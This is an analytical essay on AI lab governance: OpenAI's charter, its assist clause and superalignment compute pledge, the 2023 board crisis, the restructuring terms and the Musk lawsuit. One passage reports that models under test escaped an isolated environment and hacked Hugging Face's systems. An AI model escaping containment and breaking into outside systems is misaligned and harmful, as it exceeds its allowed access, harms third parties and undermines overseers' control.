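The phrase "feel the AGI" stayed in use while its meaning more or less reversed. This was possible because it was short and didn't specify any action. An employee who felt the AGI might want to delay a launch until the safeguards were better, or to work all weekend to launch sooner. The two people who had used the phrase most prominently as a warning had also left, and new employees could learn the words from a T-shirt without learning why Leike had used them.

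The reversal was only partial, because the phrase had never been purely a warning. The Atlantic described Sutskever's refrain as enthusiastic, and people chanted it at a holiday party, which suggests excitement more than worry. He seems to have meant that AGI would be both wonderful and dangerous, but the merchandise reflected only the wonderful part.

This makes it hard to measure a lab's safety culture by its symbols. A visitor who counted how often employees used the phrase in 2022 and again in 2026 might conclude that the culture was intact. An internal survey that asks whether staff identify with the company's mission could be misleading in the same way.

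### Charter, pay and an annual vote

OpenAI's charter, which it published in 2018, had a more practical role. *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), which draws on three days at the company's office and nearly three dozen interviews, reports that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the charter. It also reports that Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, recited the charter "like scripture". Hao described the charter in such religious terms that The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) compared it to a biblical text.

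Hao quoted the pay rules from an internal spreadsheet that listed what OpenAI expected of technical staff at each level of seniority. The spreadsheet had a column for culture alongside those for engineering and research. At level 3, employees had to "understand and internalize" the charter. At level 5, they had to make sure their own and their teammates' projects were consistent with it. At level 7, they were responsible for upholding and improving the charter, and for holding others to it.

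Selznick thought values depend on mundane administrative arrangements like this one. A senior engineer who objected to a project could say that raising the objection was part of the job. Pay reviews also recur, so they could remind people of the charter long after the excitement of a retreat had faded.

Whether the rule favoured safety depends on how managers applied it. The charter commits OpenAI to safety but also to staying at the leading edge of AI, so a manager could have rewarded an engineer for either caution or speed. Hao also found the company obsessed with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its employees, so a manager might have treated open criticism of a launch as a failure to live by the charter.

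Only specific cases would show which happened. If OpenAI had promoted someone for stopping a risky project, or refused a raise to someone who ignored a safety problem, that would be good evidence that the charter influenced decisions through pay. Hao's account shows that the rule existed by early 2020, but not that it changed a safety decision or lasted as the company grew.

OpenAI's *Interview guide* also recommends the charter to job candidates as general reading, along with the company's research and blog posts. This encourages candidates to learn to discuss the charter, whether or not they believe it.

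According to Hao, employees also voted every year on when AGI would arrive. Their estimates varied widely, but half expected it within 15 years. The vote was more a ritual than a forecast, since most employees saw it as a fun way to bond.

The vote could have mattered for safety if OpenAI had used it in planning, for instance by agreeing to expand its safety research whenever the median estimate fell below ten years. Hao reports no such rule. Even if staff took the result seriously, an early date could have led some to prepare more carefully and others to hurry to beat a rival.

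### A shared vocabulary

*Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Hao's book, traces some of the language used at OpenAI to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to the overlapping AI safety community. Members of this community talked about their "timelines", or how soon they expected AGI, and their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI causing a catastrophe. People on online forums encouraged others to take jobs at the labs that seemed to need more watchdogs, and both OpenAI's safety teams and Anthropic recruited from the community.

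This recruitment is an example of the selection effect, because many of these employees were worried about AI before they attended any company ceremony. A lab's culture might still help them keep their convictions while working on a commercial product.

Terms from discussions of AI risk could also support arguments against waiting. One term Hao found in OpenAI's 2021 research plan was "hardware overhang", the idea that if computer chips keep improving while AI development stands still, the next advance could use all that spare power at once and cause a sudden jump in abilities. Altman used this argument in a February 2023 essay, writing that building AGI sooner would probably mean a slower and safer transition, partly because there would be less of an overhang.

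Hao describes the industry's rival camps, nicknamed Doomers and Boomers, as "preaching from the same bible". Both treated AGI as increasingly certain and thought that people like themselves should control it. Many Doomers at OpenAI felt the company had taken work they began for safety reasons, such as training models on human feedback, and used it to build commercial products. Their language spread along with their research, but this did not give them control over how the company used either.

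### Customs at Anthropic, Google and newer labs

Anthropic's best-documented custom is a regular talk by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he speaks to the whole company every two weeks, working from a three- or four-page document. Employees call the talk a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he says he tried to resist. He discusses topics such as the company's products, the industry and world events, and answers questions.

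The talks, which Amodei gives often, have several of the ingredients in Collins's model. They also let employees ask why the company made a particular decision. But this description comes from Amodei, who has an obvious interest in presenting his company's culture as open. A useful test would be whether an employee's question has ever led him to change a safety decision.

Anthropic's co-founders have also all promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. This pledge is specific and, if they keep it, extremely expensive, so it is a stronger signal than a slogan. It suggests that the founders are not mainly after personal wealth, but it doesn't show that they would hold back a dangerous model.

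The pledge could even work against caution. Suppose a founder owns shares worth $5 billion, and a successful launch would raise their value to $6 billion. Delaying the launch would cost the founder $1 billion without the pledge, but a pledge to donate 80% would split that loss into $200 million for the founder and $800 million for the founder's chosen charities. A selfish founder would then have less reason to hurry, but one who cares about the charities would have as much reason as before and could more easily justify hurrying because most of the money would go to them.

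The link between a slogan and a decision is clearer at Google, although the case involved the wider company and not DeepMind. In April 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. They quoted Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil". In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract.

On the five-part test, the employees invoked the motto before the decision, and the company gave up some business. But the motto was too vague to settle whether Google should do military work, and some supporters of the contract presumably didn't think it was evil. A large protest, with some employees resigning, would probably also have worried Google's managers whatever the company's motto. The motto seems to have given employees a convenient way to accuse the company of hypocrisy, much as critics used "Beyond Petroleum"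 against BP.

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said that safe superintelligence would be its only goal and product. The name is harder to reinterpret than "feel the AGI", and dropping the word "safe" would be embarrassing. But the name does not specify how safe a system must be before the company releases it.

| Practice | Who described it | Closest safety decision |
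|---|---|---|
| Burning an effigy at OpenAI | The Atlantic, from two people familiar with the event, and Hao's book | A new safety team in 2023, with no evidence that the effigy influenced it |
| "Feel the AGI" | The Atlantic, Leike in his resignation message, and The New Yorker | None identified |
| Charter-linked pay at OpenAI | Hao, from an internal spreadsheet | None identified |
| Annual AGI vote at OpenAI | Hao, after visiting the office | None identified |
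| Amodei's talks at Anthropic | Amodei | None identified |
| Anthropic founders' giving pledge | Amodei | None identified |
| "Don't Be Evil" at Google | Employees, in their letter | Google's decision not to renew Project Maven |

### What an observer would need to see

Hao wrote or co-wrote the main accounts of the effigy, the chant, the charter-linked pay and the vote. According to Fortune, her book draws on interviews with some 90 current and former OpenAI employees, so it rests on much more than one person's memories. But the many articles that repeat these stories don't independently confirm them, because they would also repeat any mistake or misleading emphasis in the original accounts.

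OpenAI also attracted unusual attention because ChatGPT made it famous and Altman's dismissal gave reporters a reason to investigate and employees a reason to talk. Its customs may therefore be better known than those of other labs even if they are no stranger. Hao told Mashable that OpenAI promised for months to cooperate with her book but never did, which left her with less of management's side.

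Employees also had reasons to keep quiet. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's departure agreements restricted what people could disclose and barred them from criticising the company. Someone who found the company's ceremonies boring or harmless had little reason to risk a dispute by describing them. Reporters are also more likely to mention a chief scientist burning an effigy than a weekly meeting about test results.

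The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for two years, gave a less dramatic account in *Openness on OpenAI*. He wrote that he had never found a room where people laughed at those who took safety seriously. The people he met were earnest about the mission, though he acknowledged that he had mostly dealt with colleagues who cared about safety. His experience is evidence against the idea that the whole culture was a cynical performance. It is weaker evidence about how the company made decisions, because sincere people can still launch a product too early.

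Better evidence would have to come from an ethnographer, a researcher who spends months or years observing a group from inside. Kunda had that kind of access at Tech. A similar study of an AI lab would need to include the meetings where people decide whether to release a model. The researcher would have to take notes before anyone knew how the release had gone, because people tend to remember their own arguments more favorably after a success or a disaster.

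The notes should record who mentioned the charter or a slogan, whether they used it to argue for waiting or for launching, and whether anyone changed their mind. Decisions in which nobody mentioned the mission are just as important, because they provide a comparison. If the lab delayed risky models equally often with and without such appeals, the appeals probably didn't affect its decisions.

Pay and promotion records would help show how objecting affected someone's career. The researcher could also check which internal chat messages received the "Feel the AGI" emoji. If employees put it on warnings about dangerous test results in 2022 but almost entirely on product announcements by 2026, that would be much better evidence of a change in meaning than a plaque.

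A researcher working inside a lab would need its permission to publish unflattering findings, and the lab has commercial secrets to protect. Outsiders can still compare a lab's published texts with its public decisions. OpenAI's charter is the most detailed of the texts its employees were supposed to internalise.

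## OpenAI's charter and mission statement compared with its decisions

OpenAI published its charter, which is about a page long, in April 2018. In it, OpenAI says its mission is to make sure that all of humanity benefits from AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI intended to try to build AGI itself, but wrote that it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others reach the same outcome.

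In the charter's principles, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for everyone's benefit, and wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". (A fiduciary has to put someone else's interests first.) It promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It argued that it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to cooperate with other institutions, though it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew.

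Most labs could agree to most of OpenAI's charter and mission statement. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic making similar promises to benefit humanity. One difference is that Lévesque takes Anthropic's promise from its certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates a company, and OpenAI's from its charter, a page on its website.

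The charter's assist clause is much more unusual. OpenAI committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The stated reason was concern that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

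Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was a researcher at OpenAI in early 2018. According to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's article in The New Yorker, he began drafting the charter then because he wanted a clear statement of what OpenAI would and would not do. He spent weeks arguing for the assist clause with Altman and Brockman.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. If researchers at Google came close to building a safe AGI, OpenAI might have to wind itself down and hand over its resources. But OpenAI gave up very little by making the promise in 2018, when it had no commercial product and AGI seemed far away. An insincere lab could have made the same promise just as easily and dropped it once keeping it meant a large sacrifice. The charter also leaves open who would judge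 whether a rival was safety-conscious and what assisting it would involve.

### Microsoft's power to block mergers

The clause came under pressure within about a year, when OpenAI was negotiating a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in spring 2019. Amodei, who led the safety team, had helped pitch the deal to Bill Gates, but many on his team feared that Microsoft would add terms that overrode OpenAI's ethical commitments.

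Farrow and Marantz reported what happened next, mainly from Amodei's notes and recollections. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the assist clause, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that it now included a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. Altman denied the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman told the reporters he doesn't remember this.

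Amodei's figure is probably too high. The charter does not mention mergers, and OpenAI could have helped another lab without one, for instance by stopping its own training runs, publishing its methods or lending staff. Microsoft's rights also excluded AGI technology until 2025, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a coalition of the company's critics. Still, the most valuable help would have been OpenAI's researchers, models and computing power together. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have handed over all three without something like a merger, which Microsoft could have blocked after the deal.

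OpenAI gave up some of its ability to keep the assist clause later when it granted Microsoft a merger veto in 2019, though it did not break the clause then, because nobody was close to AGI. The other parts of the five-part test favour treating this as a real case of a commitment giving way. The clause was fairly specific, $1 billion was at stake, and Amodei cited the clause before the deal closed. Selznick's theory also predicts this kind of erosion, since a merger veto in an investment contract looks like a routine protection for the investor. Whatever Microsoft thought of the charter, it had an obvious reason to want a veto, because it did not want to invest $1 billion in a company that might then merge with Google.

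This account comes from only one side, which is its main weakness. Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, though he had kept notes on Altman and Brockman for years before that. The contract would show whether the provision existed and how much it covered.

Relations got worse, and months later, according to the notes, Altman accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who worked on safety and policy, of plotting a coup. (Altman recalls accusing them only of "political behavior".) In 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. In *OpenAI #16*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the merger provision is important for understanding why Amodei left. It can't be the whole explanation, since Amodei stayed for more than a year afterwards and had many other complaints. But the dispute over the assist clause did help to create Anthropic, which is now an obvious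 candidate for OpenAI's assistance.

### Both sides appeal to the mission

In November 2023, OpenAI's mission came up in an argument about whether the company should continue to exist. When the directors announced Altman's firing, they wrote that OpenAI was structured to advance its mission and that they remained committed to that mission. Executives then told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission.

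Sutskever described the directors' reply in a 2025 deposition for OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He testified that Helen Toner, a fellow director who specialised in AI policy, said something to the effect that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly. In their letter demanding Altman's return, staff had accused the directors of saying this and of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

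The charter partly supported Toner, since it makes humanity OpenAI's main duty and allows for others to fulfil the mission in its place. A company that must stay open whatever the danger cannot keep a promise like the assist clause. But closing OpenAI that week would not necessarily have helped anyone. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who left with him, so many of the same people would probably have built the same technology inside an ordinary corporation, with no non-profit board above them. Toner later said the directors had wanted to strengthen OpenAI. Both sides could sincerely claim to be serving the mission, because it describes a good outcome without specifying which company has to produce it.

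The directors' main stated reason for firing Altman was his lack of candour, and they did not name a model they wanted to stop. Sutskever had sent three of them secret memos that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and drew on some 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents. Some of the accusations concerned safety. In December 2022, for example, Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features. The directors also learned from an employee that Microsoft had launched an early version of ChatGPT in India before finishing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned this in many hours of briefings.

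Candour and safety were closely connected, because directors who are supposed to put humanity first can't do so if the chief executive gives them false information about safety reviews. OpenAI played this connection down. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for the company, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. Dismissing a chief executive is also only indirectly a safety decision, so the crisis is better evidence of who controlled OpenAI than of whether its charter affected the release of a model.

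Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that during the crisis the directors also approached Amodei about a merger with Anthropic, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman, but that the idea made little progress. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had approached the other first, and that he was very unhappy about the proposal.

There is no sign that the directors were applying the assist clause when they considered a merger with Anthropic, although merging with a safety-conscious rival closely resembles what the clause describes. They needed a new chief executive, and nobody is known to have argued that Anthropic was about to build AGI. Microsoft could have blocked the merger anyway if the provision that Amodei found in 2019 was still in force.

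Altman returned in less than five days because the directors had little bargaining power. The investment firm Thrive had been about to buy shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which would have let many employees cash out millions of dollars. Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back. Some employees who hesitated to sign the staff letter got calls from colleagues pleading with them to sign. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of what employees thought the mission required. Sutskever later testified that he changed sides because he felt OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away. He, Toner and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their board seats.

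The non-profit board was the strongest protection OpenAI had given its mission, since the directors could fire the chief executive even if that destroyed the company. They used this power once and then had to reverse the decision. In the government agency Tilcsik studied, a ceremonial procedure was followed in practice once people who believed in it gained authority. OpenAI's directors already had formal authority, but it gave them little control because employees could leave and investors could withhold their money.

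### The word "safely"

Around the time of the crisis, OpenAI's tax returns described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The mission statement no longer includes the word "safely", and critics have treated the change as a confession. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page from October 2026, has a heading stating that the company removed safety from its mission.

American non-profits have to describe their mission or main activities on an annual tax return. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, extracted OpenAI's wording for every year from 2016 to 2024. He notes that the wording has some legal weight, because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation is sticking to its mission and should keep its tax exemption.

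| Tax years | Stated goal or mission | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, and share plans openly | Help the world build "safe AI technology" |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without the promise of openness | The same |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | The same |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy "safe AI technology" |
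| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The 2021 wording, plus "safely" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None |

"Safely" was in only two of the nine returns and was not part of the founding mission. But the adjective "safe" appeared every year until 2023, so OpenAI did remove all mention of safety from the form in 2024.

OpenAI may have dropped "safely" only because it replaced a long, slightly dated paragraph with its standard mission sentence. The 2024 wording is almost identical to the mission sentence in the charter, which has never included "safely" and is four years older than the first tax return that did. The mission that binds the non-profit is also in its certificate of incorporation, and changing the tax form does not change the certificate.

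A less innocent explanation is also possible, but a different deletion is better evidence for it. Every tax return up to 2023 described OpenAI's work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and the 2024 return dropped the phrase. OpenAI would have prepared that return during 2025, when the phrase would have been awkward to repeat because the company was negotiating a new structure that would give investors ordinary shares.

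Neither deletion is evidence that a safety decision changed. "Safely" was on the form for two years, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4 and its directors discovered the missing safety approvals. If the word had no visible effect in those years, removing it probably didn't have much effect.

### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have lost control of the business and become a charity working on subjects such as health care and education. But California, where the non-profit operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, both have legal authority over it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case are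 all of humanity.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to leave the non-profit in charge. In October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised recapitalization plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) list the terms.

| Subject | Main requirement | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
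|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests | Critics called the company "potentially noncompliant" |
| Safety committee | It belongs to the non-profit and can halt a release, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow it | It had formally requested two delays |
| OpenAI Charter | Publish it (California) and use its principles to carry out the mission (Delaware) | Still online |
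| Separate directors | A second director who sits only on the non-profit's board, within a year | Appointed in September 2026 |
| Public reporting | A report on progress toward the mission at least once a year | None published by September 2026 |

The rule about safety and security decisions did the most to make OpenAI's mission enforceable. It binds the directors because it is in the new company's certificate of incorporation. Neither California nor OpenAI can end their memorandum alone, and they agreed that a court in San Francisco would settle disputes over it. If the directors ignored the mission to please investors when making a safety decision, the attorney general could sue, so these terms are no longer just symbolic.

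The mission already had some practical force before the restructuring. Attorneys general had power over the non-profit, which managed the whole business, and its mission came before profit in every kind of decision. Now the mission comes first only in safety and security decisions, and it is unclear to outsiders what "safety and security" covers. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example. The restructuring therefore made the mission easier to enforce, but in fewer kinds of decisions.

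The assist clause gained much less legal force. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office described the charter as one of the key concessions the state had won. The coalition thought OpenAI had recommitted itself to the clause by accepting the charter. But it said the clause would legally bind the new company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. California requires OpenAI only to publish the charter. Delaware's condition is stronger because the company must use the charter's principles, but those include staying at the cutting edge, so a judge would struggle to decide that launching a model violated them.

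The committee's delays are the best evidence that the new terms matter. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay "two times", that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. These are safety decisions, and a company may lose customers when it delays a model. The public does not know what the committee was worried about, whether anyone cited the mission, or whether OpenAI's staff would have delayed the models without being asked. The delays may also have come before the restructuring, since the committee had similar powers from 2024.

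In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain argued that the hack was foreseeable and therefore questioned whether OpenAI was obeying the mission-only rule.

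That rule is hard to apply to a case like this because it governs people's reasons. An employee who thinks only about the good of humanity can make a terrible decision without breaking it. To prove a violation, a regulator would need something like a message in which a director argued for continuing the tests because a delay would upset investors. It is also unclear whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. California's attorney general has since begun an investigation, which could obtain internal messages that critics can't.

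OpenAI's record is better on terms that leave less to interpretation. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as the second director to sit only on the non-profit's board. *OpenAI Report Card* called this the bare minimum because the other nine directors still sat on both boards. But OpenAI met the requirement, which named an act and a date, as the more successful oaths in the experiments did.

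One financial term may encourage haste. The non-profit received 26 per cent of the new company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain expressed concern that this could bias the safety committee. As with the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away their wealth, a delayed launch could mean less money for charity. At OpenAI, the people who can order a delay are also directors of the charity that could lose money.

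### New principles and an old promise

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It repeats the charter's mission sentence but omits the assist clause. In June, OpenAI (2026) said in its public policy agenda that the five principles guide its work.

The closest substitute for the assist clause is a sentence under resilience, where Altman says he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure they have solved serious problems before it goes further with its own work. This is broader than the assist clause in that it could apply when no rival is ahead. But it doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration, and OpenAI could work with a rival on safety tests while still competing with it for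 customers. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, yet the statement doesn't explain what has happened to the assist clause.

The charter, including its assist clause, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. This is weak evidence that the company still believes in it, because its agreement with California requires it to keep the charter public. People familiar with OpenAI's governing documents told Farrow and Marantz that the charter had been so diluted that it was meaningless.

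OpenAI's public view of competition has also changed. In its charter, OpenAI worried about a race, but in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, it wrote that commercial competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". The statement also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proposes shared safety standards. OpenAI now seems to hope that rules for all labs will do what the assist clause was supposed to do, without any lab having to drop out.

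The clause may already require OpenAI to stop competing, depending on how close its rivals are to AGI. Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", and by September 2026 he was predicting that OpenAI would reach AGI internally by the end of the year. If he is right and other leading labs are not far behind, at least one of them may well have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, so it is hard to argue that no rival is safety-conscious.

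The trouble is the phrase "before we do". Let $T_R$ be the number of years until a rival builds AGI and $T_O$ the number until OpenAI does. The suggested trigger, taken alone, is

$P(T_R \le 2) > 0.5$

But the clause as a whole concerns a rival that gets there first, which suggests a stricter condition:

$P(T_R \le 2 \text{ and } T_R < T_O) > 0.5$

Suppose OpenAI and two rivals are equally advanced, each has a 70 per cent chance of building AGI within two years, and there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the three will. Both rivals meet the looser condition, but neither comes close to the stricter one, because each has only a 30 per cent chance of being first within two years. In a tight race between several labs, it is quite possible that no rival will ever meet the stricter condition, even though the clause was meant to prevent such a race.

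Under the looser condition, OpenAI would have to stop competing with both rivals and help both, even if they were competing with each other. If all three labs had made the same promise, each would have to stop competing and help the other two. OpenAI left such details to case-by-case agreements, but has not announced any.

Altman's confidence in OpenAI also makes the stricter condition harder to meet, because the sooner he expects it to succeed, the less likely he is to think a rival will succeed first. He can also dispute whether a rival's values are good enough, or whether its system outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The charter leaves these judgements to OpenAI, which would lose its business if it decided that the trigger had occurred.

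The looser condition has probably been met, and the stricter one probably hasn't. OpenAI has not clearly broken its promise, but it has given no public sign that it is watching for the trigger. Not For Private Gain has asked it to explain in its annual report how it would carry out the commitment. A company that took the clause seriously would have named someone to track its rivals' progress and written down what would happen if the trigger were met.

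### Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit was the most direct attempt to have a court decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He accused Altman and Brockman of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. He claimed they had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use donated money for its charitable purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves.

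On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors never reached the allegations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form. They also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether Musk's own attempts to hire OpenAI's staff counted against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

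The verdict was that Musk's claim came too late, which did not settle whether the claim had merit. It therefore does not show that OpenAI kept to its mission, or that OpenAI betrayed the mission and escaped on a technicality, as Musk described it. Musk also had a competing interest, since he founded the rival lab xAI in 2023. He was not opposed in principle to a for-profit OpenAI, because he had demanded majority control of one in 2017.

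The day after the verdict, Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. News reports from that week don't mention a filed appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would have difficulty, because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if he won, the likely result would be further proceedings in the lower court rather than a ruling that OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

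The case has been more useful as a source of records. Kolter's evidence about delayed models and Sutskever's account of the 2023 crisis both come from sworn testimony. In a 2017 diary entry that has also become public, Brockman wrote that the founders couldn't say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they were running a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". Musk's supporters can read this as an admission that the founders' commitment was already weak. But someone who took promises seriously and didn't want to make one he might break could have written the same thing. No court has yet had to choose between those readings.

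## Specific pledges put to the test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Outsiders can closely check only one promise in OpenAI's charter, and it depends on an event that may never occur. Other pledges by AI companies have come due, or come close enough that keeping them would have meant giving something up. OpenAI promised computing power for safety research, Anthropic promised to stop if its models became too capable for its safeguards, and Google and Anthropic each ruled out some military uses of their AI.

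### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment*. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI could not use the same chips for products while the team was using them, and a fifth of its computing power was potentially worth more than $1 billion.

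The promise covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI spread the 20 per cent evenly over four years while its computing power doubled every year, the pledge would take up 5 per cent of the company's computing power in the first year but only about 0.6 per cent in the fourth.

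OpenAI also described the recipient of the 20 per cent in two ways. Near the top of the announcement, right after saying it was starting a new team, OpenAI said the 20 per cent was for "this effort". Further down, it said the 20 per cent was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", to which it expected many teams to contribute.

Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got close to the promised amount. It received far less through OpenAI's regular quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One of the six said OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

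Four people who worked on or closely with the team later estimated that it actually got 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the company's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers suspected the company of keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

If those estimates are right, OpenAI broke the promise under the first two readings but not the third. Under the third, nobody can prove a breach until July 2027, three years after the team ended.

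Leike, the team's co-leader, tried to hold OpenAI to the pledge and complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. She reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities until they "reached a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

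Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after the attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the shortage went back to the start. The five sources' account resembles the government agency that Tilcsik studied, because the pledge depended on who had authority. If the other source is right, OpenAI was not keeping its pledge even while Sutskever, a co-founder, was there to argue for it.

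OpenAI did not comment on Kahn's article. Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by describing an approach to safety that relied more on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theoretical methods for future ones. In a July 2024 letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20 per cent commitment. OpenAI replied that it was upholding the commitment, which it said had always applied to safety work across the company. Altman repeated this in a post on 1 August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

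The company has a point about who would receive the 20 per cent, since its 2023 announcement did mention many teams. But "safety efforts" covers much more than superintelligence alignment. It could include work on bias or misuse of ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in 2023 as existing work that the new team would add to. The company gave the senators no figures, so they couldn't tell how much of the 20 per cent came from work it was already doing.

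On the five-part test, the pledge included a number but no schedule or method of accounting. It was expensive to keep, and Leike invoked it in time for executives to change their minds, but they didn't. This is fairly good evidence of decoupling, though it would be stronger if Kahn's sources had been named and outsiders could see OpenAI's internal budgets. The pledge could still have had some effect, because the team might have received even less without it. In December 2023 the team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one.

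The figure of 20 per cent came up again in August 2026, when OpenAI said new monitoring of its riskiest AI training and tests added about that much to the computing power they used. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total computing power this was. The monitoring may be valuable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI kept the 2023 promise.

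### Anthropic's if-then policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy avoided some of these problems by specifying what the company would do and when. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, that it was the first policy of its kind and that 11 other companies later adopted similar ones.

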